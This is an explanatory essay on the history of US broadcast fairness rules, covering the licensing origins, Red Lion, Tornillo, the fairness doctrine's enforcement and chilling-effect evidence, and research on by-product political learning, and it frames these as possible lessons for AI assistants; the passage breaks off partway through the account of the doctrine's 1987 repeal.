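# What fairness, equal-time and public service broadcasting rules can teach about AI assistants

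## Why broadcasters were regulated when newspapers were not

For most of the twentieth century, governments in the United States and Europe imposed duties on radio and television that they did not impose on newspapers. Depending on the country and the decade, a broadcaster might have to air more than one side of a dispute or offer rival candidates comparable time. One reason was that most citizens got public information through a small number of stations. Many people now get information in a similar way through AI assistants, meaning conversational systems built on a large language model that compose an answer for each user, often from web sources they retrieve. This raises the question of whether some of the old duties could be useful again. In the United States, however, those duties rested on a legal argument about radio frequencies, which AI assistants do not need in order to operate.

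The duties were arguably supposed to protect a common information base, meaning the facts, issues and arguments that most citizens of a country have encountered. There are three ways to measure it. Shared exposure is the extent to which people have come across the same news and issues. Shared factual knowledge is how much of this information they know. Exposure to opposing views is how often they encounter arguments for views they do not hold.

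A rule can raise one of these and lower another. If a regulator requires stations to air a reply whenever they air a contentious opinion, listeners hear more opposing views on the stations that comply. But some stations may drop contentious subjects to avoid the requirement, so fewer people hear about those subjects. This is a chilling effect, the avoidance of lawful speech because a rule makes it burdensome or risky. Other stations may give a poorly supported claim the same standing as a well supported one, which is false balance, and their listeners may end up knowing less. Counting the available views is not enough either. Magarian, in *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions* (2008), observed that the internet greatly increased the variety of perspectives in public discussion and also gave people new ways to narrow what they encounter.

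### Licences and the public interest

American broadcast regulation grew out of radio interference. A 1912 statute, which Congress wrote with radio telegraphy in mind, required anyone operating a transmitter to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. That was adequate while stations were few. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*, the first commercial broadcast was, by most accounts, on 2 November 1920, when KDKA in Pittsburgh reported that day's election results. By 1923 there were several hundred stations, and the Commerce Department had put them all on two frequencies. It then spread them over 96 channels, but by November 1925 almost 600 stations filled every channel and another 175 applicants were waiting.

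The courts then took away the department's powers. A 1923 ruling held that the Secretary, Herbert Hoover, could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant, and a ruling of April 1926 held that he could not dictate a station's frequency, power or hours. In July Hoover gave up and asked the stations to regulate themselves. Over the next seven months almost 200 new stations began broadcasting on whatever frequencies they liked, while existing stations changed frequency and raised their power at will. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who gave most of these figures in the Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), wrote that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." Listeners heard what Time's *QRX* called "the howls of heterodynes", the whistling that two signals produce when their frequencies nearly coincide.

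Congress responded with the Radio Act, which President Coolidge signed on 23 February 1927. It created a Federal Radio Commission, which had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927*. The commission could grant licences for up to three years, and only where this would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Communications Act of 1934 kept this standard and passed the work to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which still regulates American broadcasting. A licensee, or station owner, could use a frequency for a limited period but did not own it.

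"Public interest" is vague, and in the 1943 case the big radio networks argued that it meant no more than good engineering. They were fighting FCC rules on their contracts with local stations, some of which barred a station from carrying any other network's programmes. In 1939 many listeners missed the World Series because a rival network held the rights and their local station could not take the broadcast. The networks said the FCC's role was only to stop signals from interfering with each other. Frankfurter answered that when two applicants both have the money and equipment to run a station, and there is room for only one, the FCC cannot choose between them on engineering grounds. It has to compare the service each would provide, which means judging programmes, at least in outline. The earlier commission had already held in 1929 that the public interest required "ample play for the free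 and fair competition of opposing views".

Most European states instead set up public service broadcasters, which have a legal duty to inform the whole public and usually have public funding and formal independence from government. The BBC became a public corporation in 1927. For decades these states allowed few or no private competitors, and they could write duties into the charter or statute that created the broadcaster. The United States left most stations in private ownership, so it had to justify imposing duties on owners who had a constitutional right to free speech.

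### Red Lion: a reply on the radio

Broadcasters were regulated under the scarcity rationale, the argument that government may regulate them because there are fewer frequencies than people who want to use them. Its classic statement is in the Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). The case began on 27 November 1964, when WGCB, a Pennsylvania radio station, carried a fifteen-minute talk by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. He said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials, and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free time to answer, and the station refused.

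The FCC sided with Cook under its fairness doctrine, a policy in force from 1949 to 1987 that required stations to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them. A station that broadcast a personal attack during such a discussion had to send the target a tape, transcript or summary and offer time to reply, whether or not the target would pay. Counsel told the Supreme Court at oral argument that the FCC and the lower court had both treated the truth of Hargis's statements as immaterial. The rule was meant to expose listeners to opposing views, and it left them to work out who was right. It could improve their factual knowledge only if the reply was more accurate than the attack.

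The Supreme Court upheld the FCC without dissent. Justice Byron White reasoned that if 100 people want licences and there are only 10 frequencies, most of them must stay off the air whatever the government does. Licence holders therefore have no better claim under the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech and a free press, than people who failed to get a licence. So, White reasoned, licences could carry conditions. The government could have split each frequency between several users by the hour or the day, and asking a single licensee to give up a little time for a reply was milder than that. He treated the licensee as a "proxy or fiduciary" for a community whose members mostly could not broadcast, and he put listeners' rights before the licensee's.

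One of the broadcasters' two serious objections was that the rules would have a chilling effect, because stations would avoid controversial issues rather than owe free time to people they disliked. White agreed that this would defeat the purpose of the rules, but he called the concern speculative. The networks had not said they would stop covering controversial issues, the FCC could insist on coverage if they stopped, and the Court could reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced coverage.

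The other objection was that frequencies were no longer scarce. White replied that in the ten largest television markets, stations and applicants had taken all 40 commercial channels in the older VHF band and 44 of the 45 in the newer UHF band. Across the hundred largest markets, though, 84 of 297 UHF channels were still free. White argued that even where channels were free, established stations had habitual audiences and network ties that a newcomer could not match, and that these advantages were "the fruit of a preferred position conferred by the Government". Unlike the argument about 100 applicants, this one would hold even if channels were empty, so long as the state had picked the incumbents.

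In a footnote, White also declined to rule on the argument that, even without scarcity, Congress may widen the range of voices wherever a few owners "sit astride the channels of communication with the general public". That open question matters for any medium that uses no frequencies.

### Tornillo: a reply in the newspaper

Five years later the justices considered nearly the same duty for a newspaper. In 1972 the *Miami Herald* printed two editorials against Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' organisation who was running for the Florida House of Representatives, and declined to publish his replies. A Florida law of 1913 gave candidates attacked by a newspaper the right to a free reply, as conspicuous as the attack, in the same type and no longer than the original, and made it a misdemeanour for the newspaper to refuse. Florida's highest court upheld the law, reasoning much as *Red Lion*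 had that it helped information flow to the public. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974).

Tornillo's side also made a scarcity argument, based on economics. When the states ratified the First Amendment in 1791, almost anyone with something to say could afford to print a pamphlet. By the 1970s, on one estimate, newspapers competed effectively in only 4 percent of large American cities, and the cost of starting a new one was close to prohibitive. Chief Justice Warren Burger described this argument at length and did not dispute it, but he rejected a compulsory right of reply as the remedy. He reasoned that ordering an editor to print something is the same kind of command as forbidding it. A reply also costs money and takes space from other material, and editors who face that penalty "might well conclude that the safe course is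 to avoid controversy". He concluded that even a reply that cost nothing would be unconstitutional, because choosing what goes into a newspaper is the editors' job. Time reported that Burger had asked at the oral argument whether the *Herald* should get half of Tornillo's time if Tornillo hired a hall to denounce it.

Burger's opinion does not mention *Red Lion*, and the two are hard to reconcile, particularly on whether reply duties would lead editors to avoid controversy. The Court dismissed that prediction as speculation in 1969, then struck down a statute in 1974 partly because of much the same prediction. The justices did not rely on a measurement of how reply duties affect coverage in either case. White, who had written the broadcasting opinion, agreed with the newspaper one. He wrote in a separate opinion that a newspaper is not a public utility and that society has to take the risk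 that debate will sometimes be incomplete. He presumably thought broadcasters could be treated differently because they were licensed.

### Is scarcity special to broadcasting?

Many people have doubted that scarce frequencies justify regulating broadcasters. The economist Ronald Coase made the main objection in 1959, and *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) sets out his case. Almost every resource is scarce. A field can't be used for wheat and parking at the same time, and the usual solution is to let people own land and sell it. Coase wanted the government to treat the spectrum the same way, by dividing it up, auctioning it, and then letting prices determine who used it.

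Judge Robert Bork applied this point to speech in the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986). He pointed out that newsprint, ink and delivery trucks are also scarce, and that not everyone who would like to publish a newspaper can. He also argued that the need to prevent interference between broadcasters does not justify regulating what they say. Government provides and polices the streets used to deliver newspapers, and no one thinks this entitles it to regulate what is in them.

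The case shows how awkward the line between print and broadcasting had become. It concerned teletext, a service that sent pages of text in the gaps of a television signal. The FCC wanted to treat teletext as print, since its users read, skipped and selected as they would with a newspaper. Bork had some sympathy with this view, but he was bound by *Red Lion*, and the text travelled over broadcast frequencies, which settled the constitutional point. In a research paper for the FCC, staff member Berresford (2005) concluded that the scarcity rationale was no longer valid.

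The best reply, in effect White's second argument, is that even if scarcity alone proves little, the government can reasonably ask broadcasters for something in return for their frequencies. It took a resource that it treated as public, gave a few firms exclusive use of it for free, and used the law to keep everyone else off. Bork's streets are a poor comparison here, since any publisher's truck may drive on them. But the reply depends on the frequencies having been free, because a firm that had bought its frequency at the kind of auction Coase proposed could say that it had already paid.

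Coase believed that Congress had overlooked the market solution. The economist Thomas Hazlett later showed that it had not. In 1926 a court had already protected an established station against a newcomer on a nearby frequency, much as it might protect a settler's claim to land. Hazlett reads the Radio Act as a bargain in which existing broadcasters accepted public interest duties in exchange for protection from new competitors. Moss and Fein allow that self-interest may have played some part, but they think legislators were largely sincere in fearing that a market would leave a few owners in control of political communication. On their account, Congress chose regulation because spectrum was limited and the medium was unusually influential, and would have settled for property rights if either condition had been missing.

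The public-gift argument looks weak for assistants, because no government grants an exclusive right to run one. The fear of a few firms having great influence over public opinion applies much better, but Tornillo's side lost when it made that argument about newspapers with local monopolies.

Scarcity was in any case an argument for having duties at all, and it gives little guidance on which ones to have. Legislators and regulators tried several, which work in quite different ways:

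- a duty to cover, under which a broadcaster must give time to public issues
- a duty of contrast, to air opposing views on those issues
- a right of reply for people whom a broadcast attacks
- candidate parity, or comparable time for rivals for the same office
- an impartiality code, a general standard of fair treatment for news and current affairs
- a public mandate, with the funding to carry it out
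- a prominence rule, under which distributors must make designated public service content easy to find
- licence enforcement, the power to refuse renewal or revoke a licence when a station neglects its duties

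## How few channels produced a shared audience

These duties applied to stations and could not make anyone watch the news. Viewers could always turn the set off or change the channel, but for about three decades they often had nothing better to change to. Most American viewers had a choice of three commercial networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, which all ran their news at around the same time. This lack of choice produced effects that are easy to credit to the fairness doctrine.

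### Learning about politics by accident

The political scientist Markus Prior writes in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) that people usually decided to watch television first and then picked the available programme they disliked least. In one study from the early 1970s, 40 percent of respondents said they watched programmes because the set was already on that channel or because someone else wanted to see them.

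The networks all offered news at the dinner hour and again late in the evening, so anyone who wanted to keep watching television watched some news, even if politics bored them. They remembered some of it, because people pick up part of what they see repeatedly even when it doesn't interest them. This is called by-product learning, because the viewers learned a little about politics while trying to relax. Prior allows that such viewers probably learned less than people who had chosen the news.

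The networks aired their newscasts at the same time, which mattered because viewers who disliked news could otherwise have switched to a comedy on another network. Researchers found that local news audiences were smaller when another station was showing entertainment, and that cable subscribers, especially less informed ones, were less likely to watch presidential debates than similar people without cable. The fairness doctrine did not set an hour for the news or stop other channels from showing entertainment at the same time.

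### What happened when viewers could choose

If this account is right, a person's taste for news should matter little when there are few channels and a lot when there are many. To test this, Prior surveyed 2,358 randomly selected US residents in early 2002 and questioned 1,650 of them again in April 2003. Respondents ranked ten kinds of programme, and he scored each person from 0 (news was their favourite) to 5 (they disliked it). Only 5 percent put news first. Half scored 4, meaning that they left news out of their top four but didn't dislike it. Respondents also answered factual questions, such as who was secretary of defense and which party controlled the Senate.

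He then predicted how many of 15 questions each person would get right in 2003. The prediction took account of their score in 2002, their education, income and other characteristics, and whether they had cable (or satellite) television or home internet. Writing E for the 0 to 5 entertainment score, the part of the equation that matters here is:

*correct answers = 0.43 × cable + 0.66 × internet + 0.03 × E − 0.23 × (E × cable) − 0.22 × (E × internet) + other terms*

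For someone with neither cable nor internet, each step towards entertainment on the scale changes the predicted number of correct answers by 0.03, which is effectively nothing. For someone with both, each step lowers it by 0.42, which adds up to about two fewer correct answers across the whole scale. Prior puts this gap at about 27 percent, compared with 9 percent between the most and least educated people.

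In the same equation, having both cable and internet is associated with about one more correct answer for someone whose favourite programmes are news, and about 0.7 fewer for someone in the indifferent half. This may explain why average political knowledge barely changed while the supply of political information grew enormously.

Voting also diverged. Among people who ranked news in their top three, having cable and internet raised the predicted chance of voting in the 2002 congressional elections from about 65 to 82 percent. Among those who disliked news or were indifferent to it, the chance fell from about 69 to 64 percent. These figures rely on self-reported voting, which tends to overstate turnout.

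The study's main weakness is that it did not observe the 1960s. Instead, the roughly 14 percent of its sample with neither cable nor home internet stood in for the old broadcast audience. People who still had neither in 2002 may have been unusual in ways that the controls missed. But controlling for each person's earlier score makes it less likely that news fans with cable knew more all along. Prior also found the cable pattern in national election surveys from 1996 and 2000, using a cruder measure of taste, but internet access did not widen the knowledge gap in those surveys. The evidence is therefore stronger for cable than for the internet. How far the claim holds in general is still disputed, as Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen (2021) noted in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*.

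### The network audience then and now

Network news viewing peaked in 1969, when half of all homes with a television were watching one of the three evening newscasts (a combined rating of 50), as were 85 percent of the sets that were switched on (a share of 85). In November 1980 the three newscasts still had a combined 52.1 million viewers, according to Pew Research Center's *Network TV*, or almost one American in four, according to The American Prospect. By November 2014 the total had fallen to 25.7 million.

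In the second quarter of 2026, ABC's newscast averaged 8.2 million viewers, NBC's 6.3 million and CBS's 3.9 million, according to Nielsen figures that Disney Entertainment Television (2026) published. The total of 18.4 million is a little over 5 percent of the population, and only about 2.5 million of those viewers were aged 25 to 54. Even these totals may overstate the networks' audiences. NewscastStudio's *ABC leads total viewers as NBC wins key demo in evening news* (2026) reports that ABC's figure now includes overnight repeats and on-demand streams. People who pick a newscast from a streaming menu have alternatives to choose from.

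Entertainment audiences have also fragmented. ABC's newscast was the most watched programme on American broadcast and cable television, including sport, in 32 of the 51 weeks of the 2025–26 season, as Katz (2026) reported in *‘World News Tonight’ Wins 10th Straight Season, Tops TV for 32 Weeks*. Its audience averaged only 8.4 million, about 2.5 percent of the population.

### What television did to turnout and to politicians

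Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, found signs that network television informed people less well than the media it replaced. His method relies on television's uneven spread. The government banned new stations during the Second World War, and the FCC stopped issuing licences between September 1948 and April 1952 while it sorted out interference between neighbouring markets. As a result, some places got television more than ten years after others.

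Large, rich cities usually got television first, which could have distorted the comparison. But signals travelled roughly 100 miles, so a rural county near Chicago got television early while a similar county elsewhere had to wait. Gentzkow compared changes in turnout across 3,081 counties, allowing for differences in population, income and earlier turnout. He also compared similar counties with each other.

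He estimated that television cut turnout in midterm congressional elections by about 2 percentage points per decade. Outside the South, this added up to 5.6 points by 1970, about half of the decline in turnout since the 1950s. The estimated effect in presidential years was smaller, and he could not rule out zero effect.

His explanation is that television drew people away from newspapers and radio, which carried more politics. NBC and CBS kept their evening newscasts to fifteen minutes until 1963, and the full text of a 1950s newscast would have filled only three columns of the *New York Times* front page. In 1952, people in counties with television were less likely to know the candidates' names, particularly those of candidates for Congress. Television reduced midterm turnout more in markets that covered many congressional districts, where a station could give little time to any one race.

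Estimates of the total effect for midterm elections range from 4.1 to 9.5 points, depending on how the effect is allowed to vary over time and between counties. Gentzkow could not say how much of it came from lost information and how much from other changes that television brought.

Gentzkow's account is compatible with by-product learning, although the two seem to conflict. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports Prior's view that more Americans voted in the 1970s because they regularly watched network news. Prior compared few channels with many, while Gentzkow compared television with the newspapers and radio it displaced, and newscasts were very short for much of the period he studied. Citizens may have lost political information when television displaced newspapers, and those with little interest in politics may have lost more when cable gave them an alternative to the news.

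Television also seems to have made politicians more moderate. In *Media and Polarization*, Campante and Hojman (2013) found that the same spread of television reduced the ideological extremism of members of the US House of Representatives. They considered whether it could have done so by changing what citizens believed or by changing which citizens voted. Turnout and extremism fell together. If the people whom media newly draw into voting are relatively moderate, as an earlier version of the paper assumed (Campante and Hojman, 2010), lower turnout should have pushed politicians further apart. They therefore concluded that television had mainly brought citizens' views closer, because it offered less variety, and that politicians had followed.

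The fairness doctrine could have caused some of this moderation. Most of the country got television after the doctrine began in 1949, so comparing counties with and without television cannot separate the effect of television from the effect of the rules governing it. But Campante and Hojman also found that exposure to network radio was correlated with lower polarisation in the 1920s and 1930s, before the doctrine existed. That is only a correlation, and the radio regulator was already calling for competing views in 1929. Still, the finding suggests that a few large networks can bring opinions closer together without a detailed rule on balance.

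### Who was left out

If opinions converged because everyone heard the same few sources, views those sources ignored had little chance of spreading. People with very different politics complained about this. In a speech in Des Moines on 13 November 1969, reprinted in Barrett's *Survey of Broadcast Journalism 1969-1970*, Vice President Spiro Agnew objected that a handful of network staff in New York and Washington decided what tens of millions of people would learn about the world. A year earlier the Kerner Commission, which President Johnson had set up after riots in American cities, had criticised the news media for presenting the country from a white point of view and for employing very few Black journalists.

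A duty to air contrasting views might not have helped, because a station could put on a supporter and an opponent of a bill and still leave out people whose concerns neither shared. Local politics also suffered, if Gentzkow is right about congressional races.

Prior thinks people were much less interested in politics than the huge news audiences of the period suggested, and he calls their political knowledge mediocre. He quotes the economist Anthony Downs, who thought forcing people to acquire information would probably do more harm, by reducing freedom, than good. In a later essay, *Conditions for Political Accountability in a High-Choice Media Environment* (2014), Prior argues that news coverage can make politicians more accountable even if many citizens ignore it. This is a good reason not to assume that democracy suffers whenever the news loses a viewer, although a well-informed minority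 does not give the public a common base of information.

### Why content rules could not have kept the audience

The Pew series allows a rough check on whether the fairness doctrine, which the FCC dropped in August 1987, helped preserve the shared audience. The three newscasts lost 6.7 million viewers between November 1980 and November 1987, and 6.4 million over the next seven years. The audience shrank at almost the same pace before and after the repeal, as one would expect if the cause was cable and other new ways to spend an evening. These figures cannot show whether the repeal changed what stations broadcast, a question researchers have mostly studied in talk radio.

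The rules may still have improved what the captive audience saw. By-product learning requires stations to air news, and the duty to cover public issues gave them a reason to do so. The duty to air contrasting views may also have exposed some viewers to arguments they would not have looked for. The government also helped limit the number of channels through the way it allotted frequencies, though it did not do this to gather an audience for the news.

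But part of the common information base existed because the technology of the time gave people little else to watch, and no rule about the content of news could have preserved that part once the technology changed. That would have required limits on the number of channels or on what other channels could show during the news. In 1985 the fairness doctrine still applied to every station in the country, but a viewer with cable could watch a film instead of the news.

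## The fairness doctrine: how it worked and how it ended

The fairness doctrine could affect what viewers saw on the news, though it could not keep them watching. Its founding text is *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees*, which the FCC issued in June 1949. Since 1941 the FCC had told stations not to broadcast their own editorials. It now allowed editorials, but it required every licensee to give a reasonable share of airtime to news and to public issues of interest in its community, and to let listeners hear the contrasting views that responsible groups held on those issues.

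At the FCC's hearings, some argued that stations should arrange for every side to appear before they covered a subject. The FCC rejected this because one side could then stop a broadcast by declining to appear. Others argued that a station did enough if it never turned away an opposing speaker. The FCC rejected that too, and said a station had to play "a conscious and positive role" in getting other views on the air.

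The doctrine left almost everything else to the station, which chose the issues, the format, the views to air and the people who would speak for each. It did not require equal airtime for each view, and a station could run a wholly one-sided programme if it aired other views at another time. The FCC based both duties on the public's right to hear, which it distinguished from any individual's right to broadcast.

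The commission enforced the two duties differently. It presumed that stations met the first, and it faulted a station for ignoring an issue only once, in a 1976 case about strip mining. The second duty applied to any controversial issue of public importance that a station chose to air, even one it could safely have ignored. A station therefore ran a bigger risk by covering a dispute than by leaving it out, as the FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) acknowledged.

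### How a complaint worked

The FCC did not monitor stations for fairness, so a case began only when someone complained, which anyone could do. Rowan (1984), a journalist and communications lawyer, followed complaints through the commission's files in *Broadcast Fairness*. The Media Institute, a group critical of television news, paid for the book.

A complainant had to name the station, say when it had broadcast the item, summarise the view it had aired, and explain why the issue was controversial and important to the public. The hard part was showing that the station had not aired contrasting views elsewhere in its schedule. Stations did not have to hand over past programmes, and the FCC would not help anyone get them. In practice a complainant had to monitor the station for a long time, or find a lawyer who knew what wording the FCC would accept.

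If a complaint got this far, the FCC asked the station to respond. It then considered whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith. That standard was much easier to meet than one requiring the coverage itself to be fair.

A case about motorcycle helmets shows how this worked. In September 1979 CBS broadcast a ten-minute report on motorcycle safety. Ed Armstrong, an officer of the motorcyclists' organisation Abate, thought it was unfair to people who opposed compulsory helmets. He wrote to CBS within days and complained to the FCC in January 1980. The FCC asked CBS for a response in September 1980 and ruled in April 1981, nineteen months after the broadcast. It counted 30 seconds in favour of helmets and 15 seconds against, and decided that CBS could reasonably believe it had presented both sides.

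The count left out most of the report, including its interviews with riders disabled in crashes. The FCC believed that judging the quality of a presentation would intrude on editing. Counting seconds kept the government out of most editorial questions, but it is a crude measure of what viewers took from the programme.

When a station lost a fairness complaint, the FCC usually put a letter of admonition in its file or asked how it planned to restore the balance. In 1980 KKHI, a San Francisco radio station, ran 135 advertisements for a ballot proposition to repeal rent control and apparently nothing against it. The FCC gave the station four days to respond to a complaint. KKHI said it had offered opponents one free spot for every five paid ones, and the FCC found this answer inadequate. The station then gave opponents 42 free spots, which brought the ratio of supporting to opposing spots to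 about 1.4 to 1 for the last month of the campaign. That year the FCC also accepted a ratio of 5.4 to 1 from a San Francisco television station that had carried advertisements against a tax on oil companies.

Few complaints ended like KKHI's. Between 1973 and 1976 the FCC recorded 49,801 fairness complaints. It asked stations about roughly 4 in every thousand and upheld roughly 1 in every thousand. In fiscal year 1980 it recorded 10,301, passed 28 to stations and upheld 6. In 1981 it recorded 5,932 and ruled against stations three times, each time for failing to identify a sponsor properly and never for imbalance alone.

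Complaints succeeded more often than these figures suggest. Telephone calls made up 80 to 90 percent of the total, and the FCC did not act on a call unless the caller followed it with documents. About 36,000 of the complaints from 1973 to 1976 concerned a single programme, *Guns of Autumn*. In an election year the FCC received perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 letters, so the six successes of 1980 amount to roughly one for every 170 to 330 letters. Those odds were still very poor, and the FCC intended them to be. "Of course we make it tough," said Milton Gross, who ran the complaints branch. In a form letter, his staff told complainants that if stations had to answer every complaint, they might avoid controversy and broadcast only bland programmes.

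Most of the doctrine's influence was informal. Andrew Schwartzman directed the Media Access Project, a law firm for groups seeking airtime. He told Rowan that 90 to 95 percent of the serious inquiries the firm received were settled without the FCC. Stations had good reason to settle. The National Association of Broadcasters, their trade association, estimated that lawyers for even a minor fairness dispute would cost $1,000 to $3,000, and giving away a few spots in unsold time was cheaper. An organised group with a lawyer could therefore benefit considerably from the doctrine, though it was almost useless to an individual viewer.

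### Free time and rights of reply

Many of these settlements relied on the Cullman principle, which the FCC laid down in 1963. It applied when a station sold time for one side of a controversial issue, had not aired the other side and had no plans to. The station could not reject a suitable presentation of the other side on the grounds that nobody would pay for it. It had to provide the time free, though not necessarily as much as the paying side had bought.

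The principle was most useful in ballot campaigns, where one side often had far more money. In California in 1982, supporters of a handgun control measure said their opponents had put more than $700,000 into the campaign. Michael Gendler, who negotiated for the supporters, got free time on 70 radio stations and 10 television stations, usually one spot for every three or four paid ones. He valued it at $40,000 to $50,000. In Maine in 1980, opponents of a nuclear plant negotiated free time worth $200,000 to $300,000. Voters heard arguments that one side could not have paid to broadcast. Some broadcasters complained, however, that groups spent their money on newspapers and billboards and then asked for free airtime.

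Under the general doctrine, a station could summarise the opposing case itself or choose someone else to present it, but two other rules gave airtime to particular people or groups. The personal attack rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Red Lion*, entitled an identified person or group to respond to attacks on their honesty, character or integrity, unless the attacks were made in newscasts, news interviews or live coverage of news events. The political editorial rule entitled a candidate's rivals to respond when a station endorsed that candidate.

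### Cigarettes

Hardly anyone measured whether the duty to air contrasting views changed what the public knew or did. Cigarette advertising is a partial exception. In 1967 a lawyer, John Banzhaf, complained that a New York television station carried cigarette advertisements without giving enough time to the case against smoking. The FCC agreed that the advertisements took a side on a controversial issue by presenting smoking as attractive, and it required stations that carried them to devote significant time to the health risks. It declined to require equal time, and one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette advertisements became the usual guide.

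The messages ran widely until January 1971, when a federal law took cigarette advertising off the air and broadcasters' duty to answer it lapsed at the same time. By government estimates, Americans smoked about 7 percent fewer cigarettes per adult in 1970 than in 1967. Consumption then rose slightly over the next few years. This pattern would be expected if the messages had reduced smoking more than the advertisements increased it. But cigarette taxes were also rising in the late 1960s, and the Surgeon General's warning of 1964 was still fairly new, so the national totals cannot show how much of the fall the messages caused.

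Even if the messages deserve most of the credit, cigarettes were an unusually favourable case for the doctrine. The evidence strongly supported the messages, so airing them was likely to leave people better informed. They were also short, professionally made and repeated often, like the advertisements they answered. A single studio discussion of rent control would probably have had much less effect. In 1974 the FCC stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product advertising.

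### The station that lost its licence

In theory, a station that broke the fairness doctrine could lose its licence. The FCC came closest to imposing this penalty for a breach of the doctrine in the case of WXUR, a conservative religious radio station in Media, Pennsylvania. In one broadcast, a caller blamed Jews for obscene mail, and the host agreed. The station carried a lot of political argument, and some guests disagreed with its presenters.

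An FCC hearing examiner ruled in WXUR's favour and thought it "almost inconceivable" that any station could have broadcast more varied opinions. The commissioners overruled him in 1970 and refused to renew the licence. They accepted that WXUR had aired some opposing views, but objected that people who disagreed with the presenter had to speak in an antagonistic setting. This objection went well beyond measuring airtime, and it is hard to reconcile with the FCC's refusal to judge quality in the helmet case.

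The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the decision in 1972. Two of the three judges agreed that the owners had misled the FCC about the programmes they planned to broadcast, and only one of them also relied on the fairness doctrine. Chief Judge David Bazelon dissented, arguing that listeners had lost a viewpoint and a good deal of debate.

Rowan found no case in which a station lost its licence solely for breaking the fairness doctrine. The FCC was reluctant to take licences away even in extreme cases. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, had interrupted network coverage of civil rights, and its manager had gone on air to urge white viewers to help keep a Black student out of the state university. The FCC extended WLBT's licence anyway, and stopped only when the D.C. Circuit ordered it to.

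### The evidence that the doctrine silenced stations

By the early 1980s the FCC had asked Congress to abolish the doctrine, and in May 1984 it opened an inquiry into whether the doctrine did any good. More than a hundred parties sent formal comments. In August 1985 the commission concluded that the public now had enough sources to find varied views without the doctrine. It also concluded that in practice the doctrine made broadcasters avoid controversial issues, although in 1974 it had seen "no credible evidence" of such an effect.

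Part of the case against the doctrine was the cost of defending against complaints. KREM-TV, a station in Spokane, Washington, won a dispute over its coverage of a bond issue, but the dispute lasted more than 20 months and cost the station at least $20,000 in legal fees. The city's three television stations together reported profits of about $494,000 in 1972. KREM's president and vice-president spent 80 hours on the complaint, and other staff spent about 400 hours. NBC spent about $100,000 and four years defending a documentary on abuses in private pensions.

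Broadcasters also described programmes they had dropped or turned down. A radio station in southern California abandoned a series on religious cults, and one in Pennsylvania cancelled a series on the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith. A Nebraska television company said it routinely turned down nationally produced programmes on controversial subjects unless its network supplied them. In a 1982 survey by the National Association of Broadcasters, only 45 percent of the stations that replied had aired an editorial in the previous two years.

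The American Civil Liberties Union and the Media Access Project pointed out that much of this testimony came from people who wanted the rule gone. The FCC answered that broadcasters who admitted to avoiding controversy were speaking against their own interest, since they risked their professional standing and might invite trouble with the regulator. This argument has some merit, but the FCC had already said that it wanted to end the doctrine, so the risk of trouble with the regulator was presumably small.

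A more serious problem is that nobody had counted what comparable stations aired with and without the doctrine. A station might decide against editorials because they cost money or annoy advertisers, and the survey figure does not separate those reasons from fear of the FCC. The case for a chilling effect on news and discussion programmes therefore depended mainly on what broadcasters said about their own motives.

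Some of the broadcasters' fear also came from misunderstanding. The National Association of Broadcasters, which supplied many of the examples, had published a pamphlet warning that stations might lose their licences, although this almost never happened. The FCC replied that broadcasters are not lawyers, and that a programme they cancel by mistake is still lost to the audience. That is true, but better guidance might have prevented some of these mistakes without repealing the doctrine.

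The evidence was much better for paid advertising on public issues, because some of it came from supporters of the doctrine. The Public Media Center, which helped groups get airtime, described a California campaign for bottle deposits. The campaigners wrote to all 500 of the state's stations asking for free time to answer the industry's advertisements, and suggested that stations could refuse the advertisements instead. Fewer than a third of the stations sold the industry time. In Miami, ten stations refused to sell time to a tobacco industry group after an anti-smoking group sent a similar letter. The National Rifle Association and a glass packaging trade group, which both wanted to keep the doctrine, said that stations had turned away their advertisements because of the Cullman principle.

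When a station sold time to one side and gave time to the other, voters heard both. But the same principle led other stations to refuse the advertisement so they wouldn't have to give time away, and then voters might hear neither side outside the news.

The doctrine's defenders argued that the FCC was counting only the losses. Schwartzman thought the doctrine worked best when a station and a local group agreed on better coverage without a formal complaint, so that nobody noticed it. Defenders could also point to the free airtime that groups had won in state after state. The FCC could have enforced the first duty against stations that avoided controversy, as the Supreme Court had suggested in *Red Lion*. The commission rejected this option because it would draw the government further into editorial decisions and give officials more opportunity to abuse the rule.

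Both sides were probably describing real effects. Stations turned away issue advertisements because of the doctrine, and groups without money got on the air because of it, but neither the FCC nor its opponents could show which effect was larger. Poynter (2025) reports the view of Kim Zarkin, a communication professor who has studied the FCC for three decades, that many broadcasters avoided controversial issues entirely. In 1985, however, the FCC said that the doctrine did not typically lead stations to avoid all such issues.

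### Repeal

Despite these conclusions, the FCC left the doctrine in force. Congress had mentioned the duty to air contrasting views when it amended the Communications Act in 1959, and the commissioners were unsure whether this had turned their policy into a statute that only Congress could repeal. The D.C. Circuit settled the question in 1986, in the teletext case in which Judge Bork criticised the scarcity rationale. Bork, joined by Judge Antonin Scalia, held that Congress had acknowledged the doctrine in 1959 without making it compulsory, so the FCC was free to drop it.

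The case that ended the doctrine began with advertisements for a nuclear power plant. A local activist group, the Syracuse Peace Council, complained about a television station in Syracuse, New York, that aired them. In December 1984, with its inquiry into the doctrine already under way, the FCC ruled that the station had broken the doctrine by not airing enough of the opposing side. The station's owner, Meredith Corporation, argued that the doctrine was unconstitutional, and in January 1987 the D.C. Circuit told the FCC that it had to consider this argument.

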